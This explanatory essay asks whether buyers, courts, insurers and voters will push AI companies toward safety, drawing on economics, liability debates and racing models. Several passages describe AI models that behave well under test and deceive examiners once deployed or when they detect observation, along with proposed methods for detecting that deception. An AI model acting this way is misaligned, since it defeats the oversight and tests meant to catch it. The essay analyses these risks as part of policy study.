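# Will Public Concern Make AI Safer? Buyers, Voters and the Case for Self-Correction

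## What is the argument that public concern will make AI safer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in ways that range from bad medical advice to, some researchers fear, the end of humanity. Many who study the worst of these dangers assume that only a deliberate effort by specialists will contain them. Others expect ordinary social pressure to reduce much of the danger. They argue that as people learn of the risks, customers will avoid unsafe systems, investors and insurers will charge more to back risky ones, courts will award damages and voters will ask for rules. Companies and governments will then respond because it is in their interest. Self-correction is a fall in a technology's risk that comes from this kind of pressure, without a special campaign by safety experts. If it is strong, people who want to reduce AI risk can leave the well-known problems to markets and legislatures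 and work on whatever those miss.

Buyer pressure is the incentive customers give a company when they pay more for safer products or stop using unsafe ones, and voter pressure is the incentive citizens give a government when they vote, protest or organise over a risk. A buyer can act alone and at once, but has little reason to act on a harm that falls on strangers. Voters can demand protection for everyone, but they must wait for an election, a bill and an agency to enforce it.

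The harms differ too. Everyday product harm is the kind that faulty goods have always done. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals, which missed two thirds of cases in use. Doctors can notice such misses, complain and stop using the tool. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and people could not correct such a failure afterward. So a good record against everyday harm is only indirect evidence about existential risk.

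### The six links

The argument runs as a chain.

1. People learn of the risk. News of the danger gets out of the laboratory and reaches people who don't work on AI.
2. They come to care. The risk gains salience, meaning weight in their minds when they buy or vote, as distinct from an opinion they give when a pollster asks.
3. They act as buyers, investors or voters.
4. The pressure reaches those who build AI. It changes decisions at the companies that train the most powerful systems.
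5. The response reduces the risk in question, rather than a more visible problem that resembles it.
6. It does so in time, before the harm is past repair.

If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 26 per cent of the time. This slightly understates the optimists' case, because a partial correction still saves lives and pressure can come from several sources at once, so voters' apathy matters less if insurers are alarmed. But even strong public concern can't make up for a response that arrives late or fixes the wrong problem.

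### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016) made a general case for optimism in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He argued that people who predict the future often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome. Marx expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and forecasters of resource shortages and of the Y2K computer bug made similar mistakes. Schubert thought that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but determined people prevented it. He called the error sleepwalk bias because the forecaster pictures everyone else sleepwalking into disaster.

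He gave two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. The second is that forecasters switch between predictions (this will happen) and warnings (this will happen unless somebody acts). They may do this because everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what follows from doing nothing spurs few people to act. A flat prediction of disaster spurs more, and if enough people act, they prevent the disaster and make the prediction false.

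Schubert offered this as one consideration among several. He noted that existential risk researchers have thought about the subject for a long time and may already have corrected, or overcorrected, for the bias. Optimistic forecasts can also defeat themselves by persuading people to relax. When a reader cited the cartoonist Scott Adams's rule that humanity always avoids the slow-moving disasters it can see, Schubert declined to go that far. Other readers cited the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. One pointed out that only a representative sample of past warnings could show how common the bias is, and nobody in the discussion had one. The historical argument still has this weakness, because people can pick examples of disasters that were averted or disasters that weren't to support either side.

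More useful for AI is the list of conditions that Schubert added after this exchange, under which people are likelier to sleepwalk after all:

- The catastrophe comes too fast for anyone to react, which breaks link 6.
- Its approach is hard to observe, which breaks link 1. His examples were the financial crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.
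- People can see the danger, but it lacks the salience to override nearer concerns, especially for voters. Climate change was his case, and it breaks links 2 and 3.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way, so that pressure on any one company or country achieves little. That is a failure at link 4.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought, and link 5 fails even though everybody is trying.

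AI could plausibly meet all five. The people who nonetheless expect self-correction disagree about which force will supply it.

### Buyers and courts

In its purest form, the argument requires no new laws. *Radical Optionality* (2026) sets out this position under the heading "Let the Market Handle It": competition will itself push companies towards responsible development, and government intervention is unnecessary or even harmful. The economist Robin Hanson takes a similar view, but he relies on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, as well as competition. A company whose AI cheats or injures its customers loses them to rivals and faces lawsuits, so it has reason to test and monitor its systems. Liability also protects bystanders, whom buyers have little reason to think about. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, and nobody would be left to sue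 after human extinction.

Daniela Amodei, the president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the case from the seller's side. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, from January 2026, she said that business customers had chosen Anthropic's Claude models for their guardrails, and that competitors then found they had to offer similar ones. She calls this a "race to the top". She said it also happened in hiring, where job candidates told rival companies they would be more interested in joining if there were a team for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the rivals set up such teams.

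*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar process. In the model, firms that build products on another company's AI bear costs when it misbehaves, so a provider can charge them more for access to a safer system. Competition among these firms generally raises the provider's spending on safety.

Amodei sells the product, which is a reason to want evidence beyond her word. Her examples of what customers dislike, invented facts and harmful answers, are also problems that a customer can notice. She has since qualified the claim. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) introduced and published in June, she said that safety and sales had been "100% in alignment" until fairly recently, but that models now gain abilities so fast that the two diverge over time. Anthropic had held back a new class of model because attackers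 could use it to break into computer systems, and it wanted defenders to patch their software first. Customers wanted the model straight away, so the company had to resist pressure from buyers in order to be cautious. In the January conversation, Amodei also said that governments and civil society would have to act as well as companies, though that passage was mostly about unequal access to AI.

The biggest gap in relying on commercial pressure alone is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI tools that make fake intimate images of real people. The victims never bought the tools, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. According to the report, companies have least incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

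### Ordinary regulation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that gap and think familiar laws can fill it. They write that market forces will in many cases give companies an adequate incentive to prevent accidents, and that safety regulation should cover the remaining cases. They accept that firms race each other to the bottom, as American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat lines, mines and early airlines did. Those companies could push the cost of poor safety onto others. They also knew much more about the dangers than their customers and workers, who could not easily judge them, a problem economists call information asymmetry. The racing stopped once regulators made the companies carry the cost, through inspections and standards, liability, and labels or certificates. Narayanan told O'Reilly (2025) that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood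 market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary step such as a pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect public concern to improve safety more smoothly in some uses of AI than in others. They expect some uses to resemble self-driving cars, where anyone can trace a crash to the vehicle and where, they think, the careful companies came out ahead. They expect others to resemble social media, where researchers still argue over what harm the recommendation algorithms do, companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators moved slowly. They also acknowledge that the market's punishment would come too late if a company were so large that its failure brought down civilisation.

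Their confidence rests on a premise that Narayanan and Kapoor restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. Deployment is slow and involves many people, so individuals, firms and officials get many chances to intervene, however fast the technology improves. If that is right, links 4 and 6 are fairly likely to hold.

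The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the premise in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to end up with abilities that overwhelm such limits. This matters because a system that a company uses only internally, to design the next system, has no outside buyers and few witnesses. Neither customers nor the usual safety inspectors would have a chance to act.

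Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue against the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI's economic effects but is more worried about its dangers. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Restricting which models a company may release does the first two. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, for example by paying experts to find security holes in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

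Resilience depends on legislatures passing budgets and agencies working together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this. They call its record so far "underwhelming", which is awkward for their wider position that normal policymaking is enough. They add that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into the heavier measures anyway.

### Public alarm

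The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett relies less on markets and more on governments, which he expects to act without much prompting. In November 2023 he criticised what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the habit of telling stories about AI disaster in which nobody outside the field does anything serious until too late. In one such story, a terrorist uses AI to make a virus that kills a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had called that reaction implausible, because people understand oil spills and one spill doesn't make them fear a wave of others, whereas this harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. Barnett agreed and thought recent events had strengthened the point.

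Barnett's evidence was the events of 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety (his successor revoked it in January 2025), Britain held an international summit, Congress held hearings, and leading scientists signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. All this happened while AI was still doing little damage. Barnett thought the timing showed that impressive new chatbots, rather than safety campaigners, had prompted this response. That conclusion is open to doubt because a safety organisation, the Center for AI Safety, wrote and circulated the extinction statement, whereas self-correction is supposed to work without such campaigns.

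Barnett gave three reasons to expect this pattern to continue. First, people think ahead and often take the advice of informed experts. Second, AI will improve visibly over years, which gives society time to respond to each danger in a weaker form, contrary to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI. Third, people naturally care about not being killed by machines.

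He also put the probability at 60 to 90 per cent that the United States will, before 2035, adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. By deception he mainly meant a system behaving well under test and differently once it has power. Examiners might run the model in a simulated world, disturb its internal numbers to get it "drunk" before questioning it, use a second model as a lie detector, or create many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one will expose the others. He did not claim that any of these methods would be foolproof. If the forecast comes true, it will support the first four links strongly but the fifth only somewhat, because a clever enough system could deceive its examiners and still pass the tests the law requires.

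Barnett worried more about bad regulation than a lack of regulation. He pointed to the 1998 US copyright law, which made it illegal to break digital locks even for lawful copying and may have discouraged cryptography research around the world. He also thought society might entirely miss one danger, a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that society would never let a company deploy a system that many people believed had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, could therefore become the "binding constraint" on selling AGI. He concluded that even someone who cares only about profit, or about beating China, should invest in alignment.

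Aschenbrenner based his prediction on the pandemic. In February 2020 he and others despaired that nobody was paying attention to covid, and a few weeks later the United States locked down. He expected the reaction to AGI to be a "dumpster-fire" in quality but very intense, with pressure from journalists, employees, company boards and security agencies. Even if public alarm blocked deployment in only half of possible futures, a convincing solution would still be worth a great deal of money. Barnett sees a clumsy reaction as the main danger, but Aschenbrenner thinks it can be useful, because a frightened and overcautious public raises the reward for proving that a system is safe.

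The main reply to Aschenbrenner is that companies will fix the problems that hurt sales, but the most dangerous problems may not hurt sales. A chatbot that insults people loses customers within days, so its maker trains it on human ratings until the insults stop. The result is a system that appears to do what users want. But a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being observed would look the same to customers and sell just as well. Companies would then spend their money on problems that were never going to be neglected. Worse, solving those problems could convince everyone that the more dangerous ones were solved too.

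This reply is strong against Amodei's race to the top, which depends entirely on what customers can perceive. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who was counting on governments, the press and nervous directors as well as customers, and who wanted a solution so unambiguous that experts would broadly agree it worked. He and his critics disagree about whether officials and the public will recognise the danger quickly enough, and whether they will then insist on tests that are harder to game than a customer's impression. His argument also concerns deployment, so it leaves out harm that begins inside a laboratory before anything goes on sale.

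### What would count as evidence

Link 1 is that people learn of the risk. Cases where outsiders find and publicise a failure soon after it occurs support this link, as do laws that make companies disclose failures. Cases where only the company knows of a serious failure for months count against it. Deception by the AI system is the hardest case, because even the developers might not know about it.

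Opinion polls are the usual evidence for link 2, that people come to care. They are weaker evidence than they seem because they record stated preferences, or what people say they want when asked. It would be stronger evidence if people named AI, unprompted, as one of the issues that decide their vote, and still did so months after news coverage had declined.

The test for link 3 is revealed preference, meaning what people's choices show they want. It would be good evidence if customers paid extra for the safer of two equally capable systems. Sales by a company that is both the most careful and the most capable show very little, because nobody can tell which quality customers paid for. For voters, the evidence would be elections in which AI as an issue changed the result.

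Pressure reaches the builders (link 4) when a leading developer delays a release, spends more on safety or obeys a law with penalties, and would not have done so otherwise. Promises made under pressure count for less, especially if the company drops them once a rival pulls ahead. Pressure has not reached the developer if public anger stops a data centre in one town and the developer builds it in the next.

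Everyday harm and existential risk differ most at link 5, the claim that the response reduces the risk in question. Researchers can measure whether crashes and wrong diagnoses become less frequent, but extinction has no rate to track. The best available substitute is indirect evidence, such as whether safety tests catch deception that researchers have planted in a model, and whether they keep catching it as models improve. A steady fall in embarrassing chatbot answers without progress in catching planted deception would count against the link.

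Timing, link 6, depends on whether the delay between the first credible warning and a rule or practice that works is shorter than the time AI takes to move from harmless failures to irreversible ones. The history of older technologies can help to estimate that delay. A warning shot, meaning an accident or near miss that shows many people at once that a danger is real, could shorten it a great deal. The optimists' case would be much stronger if several warning shots came early and governments acted on each within months.

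## Why would a market reward safety, and when does it stop doing so?

Economists probably understand the influence of buyers better than any other force that might make AI safer. They have worked out when customers push a company to spend the right amount on safety, and what makes that push fail. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this theory to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They concluded that AI companies have the same kinds of incentive as other firms to make safe products, but that these incentives appear to be weaker. Some of the weaknesses would disappear if buyers knew more, but others would remain even if every buyer understood the danger perfectly.

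### When buyers know the danger and bear it themselves

Suppose a safety guard adds $25 to the cost of a chainsaw and spares its owner, on average, $100 in injuries. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses this example to show how a market can produce safety without any law. Buyers who know the figures will pay up to $100 more for a saw with the guard, so the maker fits it, because leaving it off would save $25 but lower the saw's price by $100. If the guard cost $150, the maker would leave it off, and most economists would call that the right decision too, because buyers would rather keep the money. In this theory, makers should add safety until one more dollar of precaution prevents only a dollar of harm.

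Buyers seldom know such figures in advance, but reputation can partly make up for this. Suppose a company saves $20 per customer by skipping a precaution, and each customer who stays brings in $200 of later profit. Skipping the precaution pays only if fewer than one customer in ten leaves because of it. Reputation therefore protects people best when they buy often, notice failures and can switch to another seller. It also works better on companies that expect to stay in business for a long time.

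Polinsky and Shavell think these pressures are strongest for widely sold products, because reporters and regulators watch such products closely and a large company with several product lines has more to lose from a scandal. They expect a weak response when a harm is small, rare, delayed by years, hard to trace to the product, or hidden by the seller. Several of the harms people fear from AI fit that description.

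### Whether liability adds anything

Polinsky and Shavell also argued that lawsuits by injured customers often do little good. If buyers and regulators already make a popular product fairly safe, the threat of a lawsuit has less left to improve. They reviewed studies of light aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines, and found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Lawsuits are also expensive, with the two sides together spending more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

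Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the few existing studies used rough measures, so their failure to find an effect proved little. They added that aircraft were an odd test, since a manufacturer has to build a plane that stays in the air for it to work at all. They cited a 1991 study of car safety by John Graham, who judged that liability had contributed to most of the improvements he examined and had sometimes brought them sooner. They also cited a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large firms, in which liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave designers no clear direction.

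They also argue that buyers learn about a defect gradually, so it may injure many people before sales fall. They add that a lawsuit can reveal hidden facts, and the news coverage then warns customers and attracts regulators. If so, a country that abolished these lawsuits would weaken buyer pressure as well.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell said they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They accepted that lawsuits create publicity, but thought the faults of popular products would usually come out anyway. They also noted that their critics had cited no study showing that liability reduced accident rates. This is a fair point, though it is also fair to reply that hardly anyone had managed to measure the effect well.

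AI policy depends less on this dispute than one might expect. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability apply to products that regulators already police and that injure the people who buy them. They think the case for liability is stronger when the victims aren't the company's customers. Many of the possible victims of AI aren't customers, and few countries yet have binding safety rules for the most powerful systems. So even a reader who accepts their whole argument has reason to want AI companies to be liable, whether or not courts can make them pay.

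### When buyers cannot judge the product

In the chainsaw example, if buyers can't tell a working guard from a useless one, they won't pay $25 extra for something that may be worthless. A maker who fits a good guard then earns less than one who fits a cheap imitation, and the good guards disappear unless someone buyers trust can certify them.

Askell and colleagues expect AI buyers to be in a similar position to airline passengers, who can't inspect the flight software. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even specialists struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents would expose customers and everyone else to those accidents, and it fails completely if the first serious accident is irreversible.

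The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how much more developers know about their models than buyers do. Developers know which data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did in tests they haven't published, and they keep much of this private. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

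Public test scores are a poor guide to safety. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Customers who compared the scores would have missed the problem, and if they also liked the warmer tone, they would have rewarded the less reliable model by choosing it.

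Often the seller doesn't know how safe a system is either. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers can't yet give robust numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A law forcing companies to publish everything they know would help buyers learn what sellers know, but it could not reveal dangers the sellers had missed. Askell and colleagues add that an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it wants to be careful.

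### When the harm falls on outsiders

Better information also can't help much when most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose a product causes $8 of expected harm to its buyer and $92 to other people, and a safety measure that costs $20 would halve both figures. Buyers would gain $4 and everybody else $46, so society would get $50 of benefit for $20. But if a company adopts the measure and raises its price by $20, buyers who fully understand the risk will still go to a competitor, because the measure is worth only $4 to them.

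Buyers who care about strangers would help somewhat. A customer who counted each dollar of harm to strangers as 35 cents of harm to themselves would be just willing to pay for the measure, since 35 per cent of $46 is about $16. Some people are that generous, but a seller needs most of its customers to be.

A person might vote for strict safety rules and still buy the cheapest product without being a hypocrite. Suppose everyone buys one unit of the product and the harm to outsiders falls evenly on the population. If a law requires the $20 measure, each person pays $20 more and suffers $50 less harm. If only one shopper buys the safer version, that shopper pays the $20 and gets back $4.

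Liability can also give the company a reason to invest in safety. If it has to compensate every victim, the $20 measure saves it $50 in damages, so it will adopt the measure even without encouragement from customers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pizza parlour, which loses business if its pizza poisons customers but not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians.

As already mentioned, liability is limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose the $92 of expected harm comes from a one-in-a-million chance of a $92 million accident, and the company owns only $10 million. The most it can lose in court is $10 million, so its expected bill is $10 per unit. Halving the risk saves it $5 in damages and is worth $4 to its customers, a total of $9, which is far less than the $20 cost. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures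 for this reason.

AI can harm outsiders in many ways. Courts buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the defendant suffers if the prediction is biased. The firms that gain from automation are often not the ones whose workers lose their jobs. Askell and colleagues also mention harms to future generations, who can't boycott or sue anyone, and harms so diffuse that no single company is clearly to blame, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Even when a victim is easy to identify, responsibility may be divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the company that deployed it and the user.

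Private action can solve some externalities. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* compares harms that are progressively harder to fix. A noisy bakery can compensate its few neighbours, perhaps with free bread. Smoke over a whole city affects too many people for that, but a city government can measure and limit it. Global pollution requires agreement among governments, and if the damage comes decades later, today's politicians have little reason to act. The risk of human extinction from AI is global and possibly distant, and experts also disagree about whether it exists and when it would arrive. The author, an economist who has written a free-market textbook, admires markets in general but regards this risk as close to the worst case for them.

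### When being first pays

Safety work takes time and money because a company has to test its system, study how people might misuse it and sometimes delay the release. Askell and colleagues argue that a company loses much more by delaying if the first to reach the market wins most of the reward. An early leader may attract the best researchers, collect more data and make it inconvenient for customers to leave.

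When one developer cuts its testing to move faster, it improves its own chance of coming first and reduces everyone else's, so the others cut their testing to catch up. They may end up in the same order as before, but with all of them selling more dangerous systems. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. In principle, the companies could keep cutting until winning was barely worth it.

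Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't usually skip their trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and market forces have together set a minimum standard of safety in older industries. Competition is less worrying when that minimum is fairly high. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over the long run. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations may hesitate to impose a higher minimum.

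There are also good reasons to doubt that the race is always so fierce. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and some business scholars think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. A developer with a long lead can afford to slow down. Other kinds of competition, such as price wars, generally benefit the public. Askell and colleagues accept all this and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit to see how bad the incentives could get, though they don't believe this is true. They warn that describing companies this way may encourage them to behave that way.

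Sudden progress would make the problem worse. If one company's new system equaled ten years of ordinary improvement, the company might use it to cripple its competitors or seize resources. The system's value would depend little on whether customers liked it. Askell and colleagues conclude that market reactions and lawsuits would then do little to encourage safety, because both come after the fact.

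### A model of companies that build on one another's AI

Unlike chainsaw makers, companies that train AI models often sell them to other businesses rather than to the people who end up using them. Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at INSAIT in Sofia, modelled this arrangement in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the October 2026 paper behind the earlier point that business customers will pay more for a safer system. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency damages its reputation or pays the penalty, while the model's provider loses nothing directly.

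The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

At each step, a company knows what happened earlier and anticipates what will happen later, so the provider considers the fees it can charge afterwards when it decides how much to spend on safety.

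Accidents become rarer with more safety data, but each new batch of data helps less than the last. In the model, an agency's cost of serving a customer is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training. The travel agency collects *k* units of safety data and the provider collects *n*. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data is less useful to the agency than its own. A larger *β* means accidents fall faster as data accumulates.

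Each agency has a target level of safety. If the provider falls short of it, the agency makes up the difference. Otherwise, the agency spends nothing.

Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. A cartel would not count customers who merely move between its members as a gain, so it would spend less on safety. With five agencies whose services are moderately interchangeable (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that competing agencies aim for about 53 per cent more safety data than a cartel would.

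This doesn't mean that they spend too much, because industry profit is not the public's interest. Even Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which adds consumers' ordinary benefits to profits, leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. But competition also reduces the profits that each agency stands to lose, which weakens its reason to invest in safety. In some markets, more competition therefore leads to less safety overall.

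The provider may spend too little for a different reason. Its safety training makes the model more valuable to every agency, but the provider captures only part of that value in bargaining. Suppose the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription, *ρ* is one half and the agencies still do some training of their own. The provider then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

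In that case, the agencies make up the shortfall themselves, so the final chatbots are as safe as before. The loss is mainly financial, because every agency repeats work that the provider could have done once. The provider's reluctance is more dangerous when the agencies have stopped investing, because then nobody makes up the shortfall.

Tsoy also examines minimum standards. If a regulator sets a standard for the finished chatbots that is lower than what the agencies already achieve, nothing changes. A higher standard makes the agencies do more and never makes the provider do less. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, the agencies may cut their own training in response, but total safety still doesn't fall. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard could backfire, but this doesn't happen in Tsoy's model. A strict standard lowers profit, and if it is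 strict enough, agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also increase safety but reduce profit. Subsidies increase both, but the government has to pay for them.

These results support the optimists' view that commercial pressure can reach developers through the supply chain. But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, which the model doesn't fit. It deals with small failures, such as rude answers and bad advice, that become less common as training data grows. Customers notice these failures and punish the business responsible, which gives it a reason to pay for improvement. None of that would happen after a catastrophe. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce their standards perfectly and that AI doesn't allow one firm to drive its rivals out of business. This last assumption removes the huge reward for winning that makes a race dangerous.

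### Why companies might risk extinction knowingly

Katja Grace argues that even people who care a great deal about humanity might deploy an AI system they know could kill everyone. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a short analysis from the research group AI Impacts, Grace reasons that the risk any one of them adds is small and that most of the harm would fall on other people.

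For example, a person might have to choose between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. They believe that systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking control away from humanity, and they don't want that to happen. But their one case makes almost no difference to the outcome, and hiring the human would cost them $9,900 more. Millions of people could reason this way and bring about a future that none of them wanted.

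Another example is a manager deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will prove fatal to humanity. If stopping the project would end the manager's career, it is worth stopping only if the manager values humanity's future more than 100 times as much as that career. Competitors raise this threshold. If there is a 90 per cent chance that another company will deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so the manager would have to value humanity's future more than 1,000 times as much as the career.

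Grace's argument is less convincing if the danger is immediate and personal. Many people would refuse a job that carried a 1 per cent chance of killing their own children. The argument is stronger when disaster would take decades to arrive, as she expects in many scenarios, because people generally care less about strangers in the future than about benefits to themselves today. It is also stronger for users, each of whom adds very little to the danger, than for the head of a leading laboratory.

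### Games and experiments about racing

Researchers have used game theory to work out how much danger competing companies would accept. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) builds on a model that Han and colleagues published in 2020. Two companies compete to develop a powerful AI system, and each can take safety precautions or skip them. A company that skips them develops its system faster, but the system may cause a disaster that wipes out the company's winnings. If both companies make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first.

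Suppose the prize is worth 100, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and a rushed system has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The prize is large enough that the direct cost of the precautions hardly matters. The model measures payoffs per unit of time, so a company that finishes 1.5 times as fast has its winnings multiplied by 1.5. The middle column of the table gives the average payoff to one company. The last column includes a further loss of 100 to both companies if either causes a disaster, a loss that the original model leaves out.

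| The company's choice and its rival's | Disaster destroys only the winner's prize | Disaster also costs each company 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| It rushes, the rival is careful | 75 | 25 |
| It is careful, the rival rushes | 0 | −50 |
| Both rush | 37.5 | −12.5 |

In the middle column, a company does better by rushing, no matter what its rival does. If the rival is careful, rushing brings 75 instead of 50, and if the rival rushes, it brings 37.5 instead of nothing. Both companies therefore rush and get 37.5 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful.

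Bova and colleagues call the range of risks in which this happens the dilemma zone. With the speed advantage in the example, it runs from about 33 to 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, rushing is so dangerous that companies learn to be careful. Below 33 per cent, the companies as a group profit from rushing, so a rule that slowed them down would be overregulation by the model's standard. But that standard includes only the companies' payoffs. If it also included the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, the dilemma zone would begin at a much lower risk.

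The exact percentages depend on simple assumptions and shouldn't serve as forecasts, but they show that companies can keep taking a risk long after it has become bad for the companies themselves. The companies in this model know the risk exactly, so better information would not solve the problem.

Bova and colleagues then add private inspectors, whom AI companies would have to hire and the government would help to pay. Rewarding inspectors for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because companies behave well when they know an inspector is competent, so the best inspectors catch nobody and earn nothing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying inspectors unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. This works only if the government can discover what the inspectors missed.

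*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar race with human participants. The researchers paired them anonymously and asked each to represent a company competing for technological supremacy. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, and the player with the most development steps at the end won. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

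That result fits the theory that a company with a comfortable lead has room to be cautious, and suggests that the companies in second or third place may be the greater worry. If so, praising the safest company does little good when a desperate competitor determines how fast the others move. Still, participants in a laboratory know that nobody will die if they choose badly. A real executive might be more careful, or might face much greater pressure from investors.

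### Whether the developers' own deaths change the incentive

The obvious objection to all these arguments is that human extinction would kill developers too, whereas an ordinary externality, such as factory smoke, mainly harms other people. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a note that companies will take a disaster into account if it also harms them or their customers, though perhaps not enough.

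*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that a worker who fears extinction may reasonably stay at an AI company, because the company would hire a replacement. One reader answered that this excuse doesn't work for a chief executive, who can move the company's money and staff away from making AI more powerful. A chief executive who wants to live and believes the danger is close has a strong reason to do so.

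In the last column of the table, where a disaster costs both companies 100, a company whose rival is careful gets 50 by being careful too and 25 by rushing. So if both are careful, both have reason to stay that way. This is an improvement on the middle column, where a careful company always had a reason to rush. But if one company believes that the other is rushing, it still does better to rush as well, because it will share in any disaster either way and rushing at least gives it a chance at the prize.

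In the example, joining the race stops being worthwhile if a second racer would raise the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to more than about 71 per cent. Executives who think their participation makes the race much more dangerous therefore have reason to hold back even when a rival doesn't. Those who think they are the responsible ones, and that the world is safer if they win, will conclude that they should race.

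Companies must also agree that the danger is real. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will hardly be deterred, whatever competitors believe. When estimates differ widely, the least worried company is the most likely to rush, and the others must then decide whether to follow.

Fear of death thus makes cooperation easier but does not guarantee it. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust each other, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose little if a rival cheats, they gain little by cheating themselves, and they lose a lot if everyone cheats. The prospect of extinction strengthens the last condition, but it does not give a company a way to find out whether its rivals are being careful. In the table, a company that is careful while its rival rushes gets the worst result.

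## Did buyers make earlier products safer?

In theory, buyers influence safety most when they know a product is dangerous and would suffer the harm themselves. The histories of aerosol sprays, cars, airlines, cigarettes and social media only partly support this. Buyers turned away from spray cans fastest, although each had almost nothing to gain personally, and turned away very slowly from cigarettes, which were killing them.

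### Aerosol sprays

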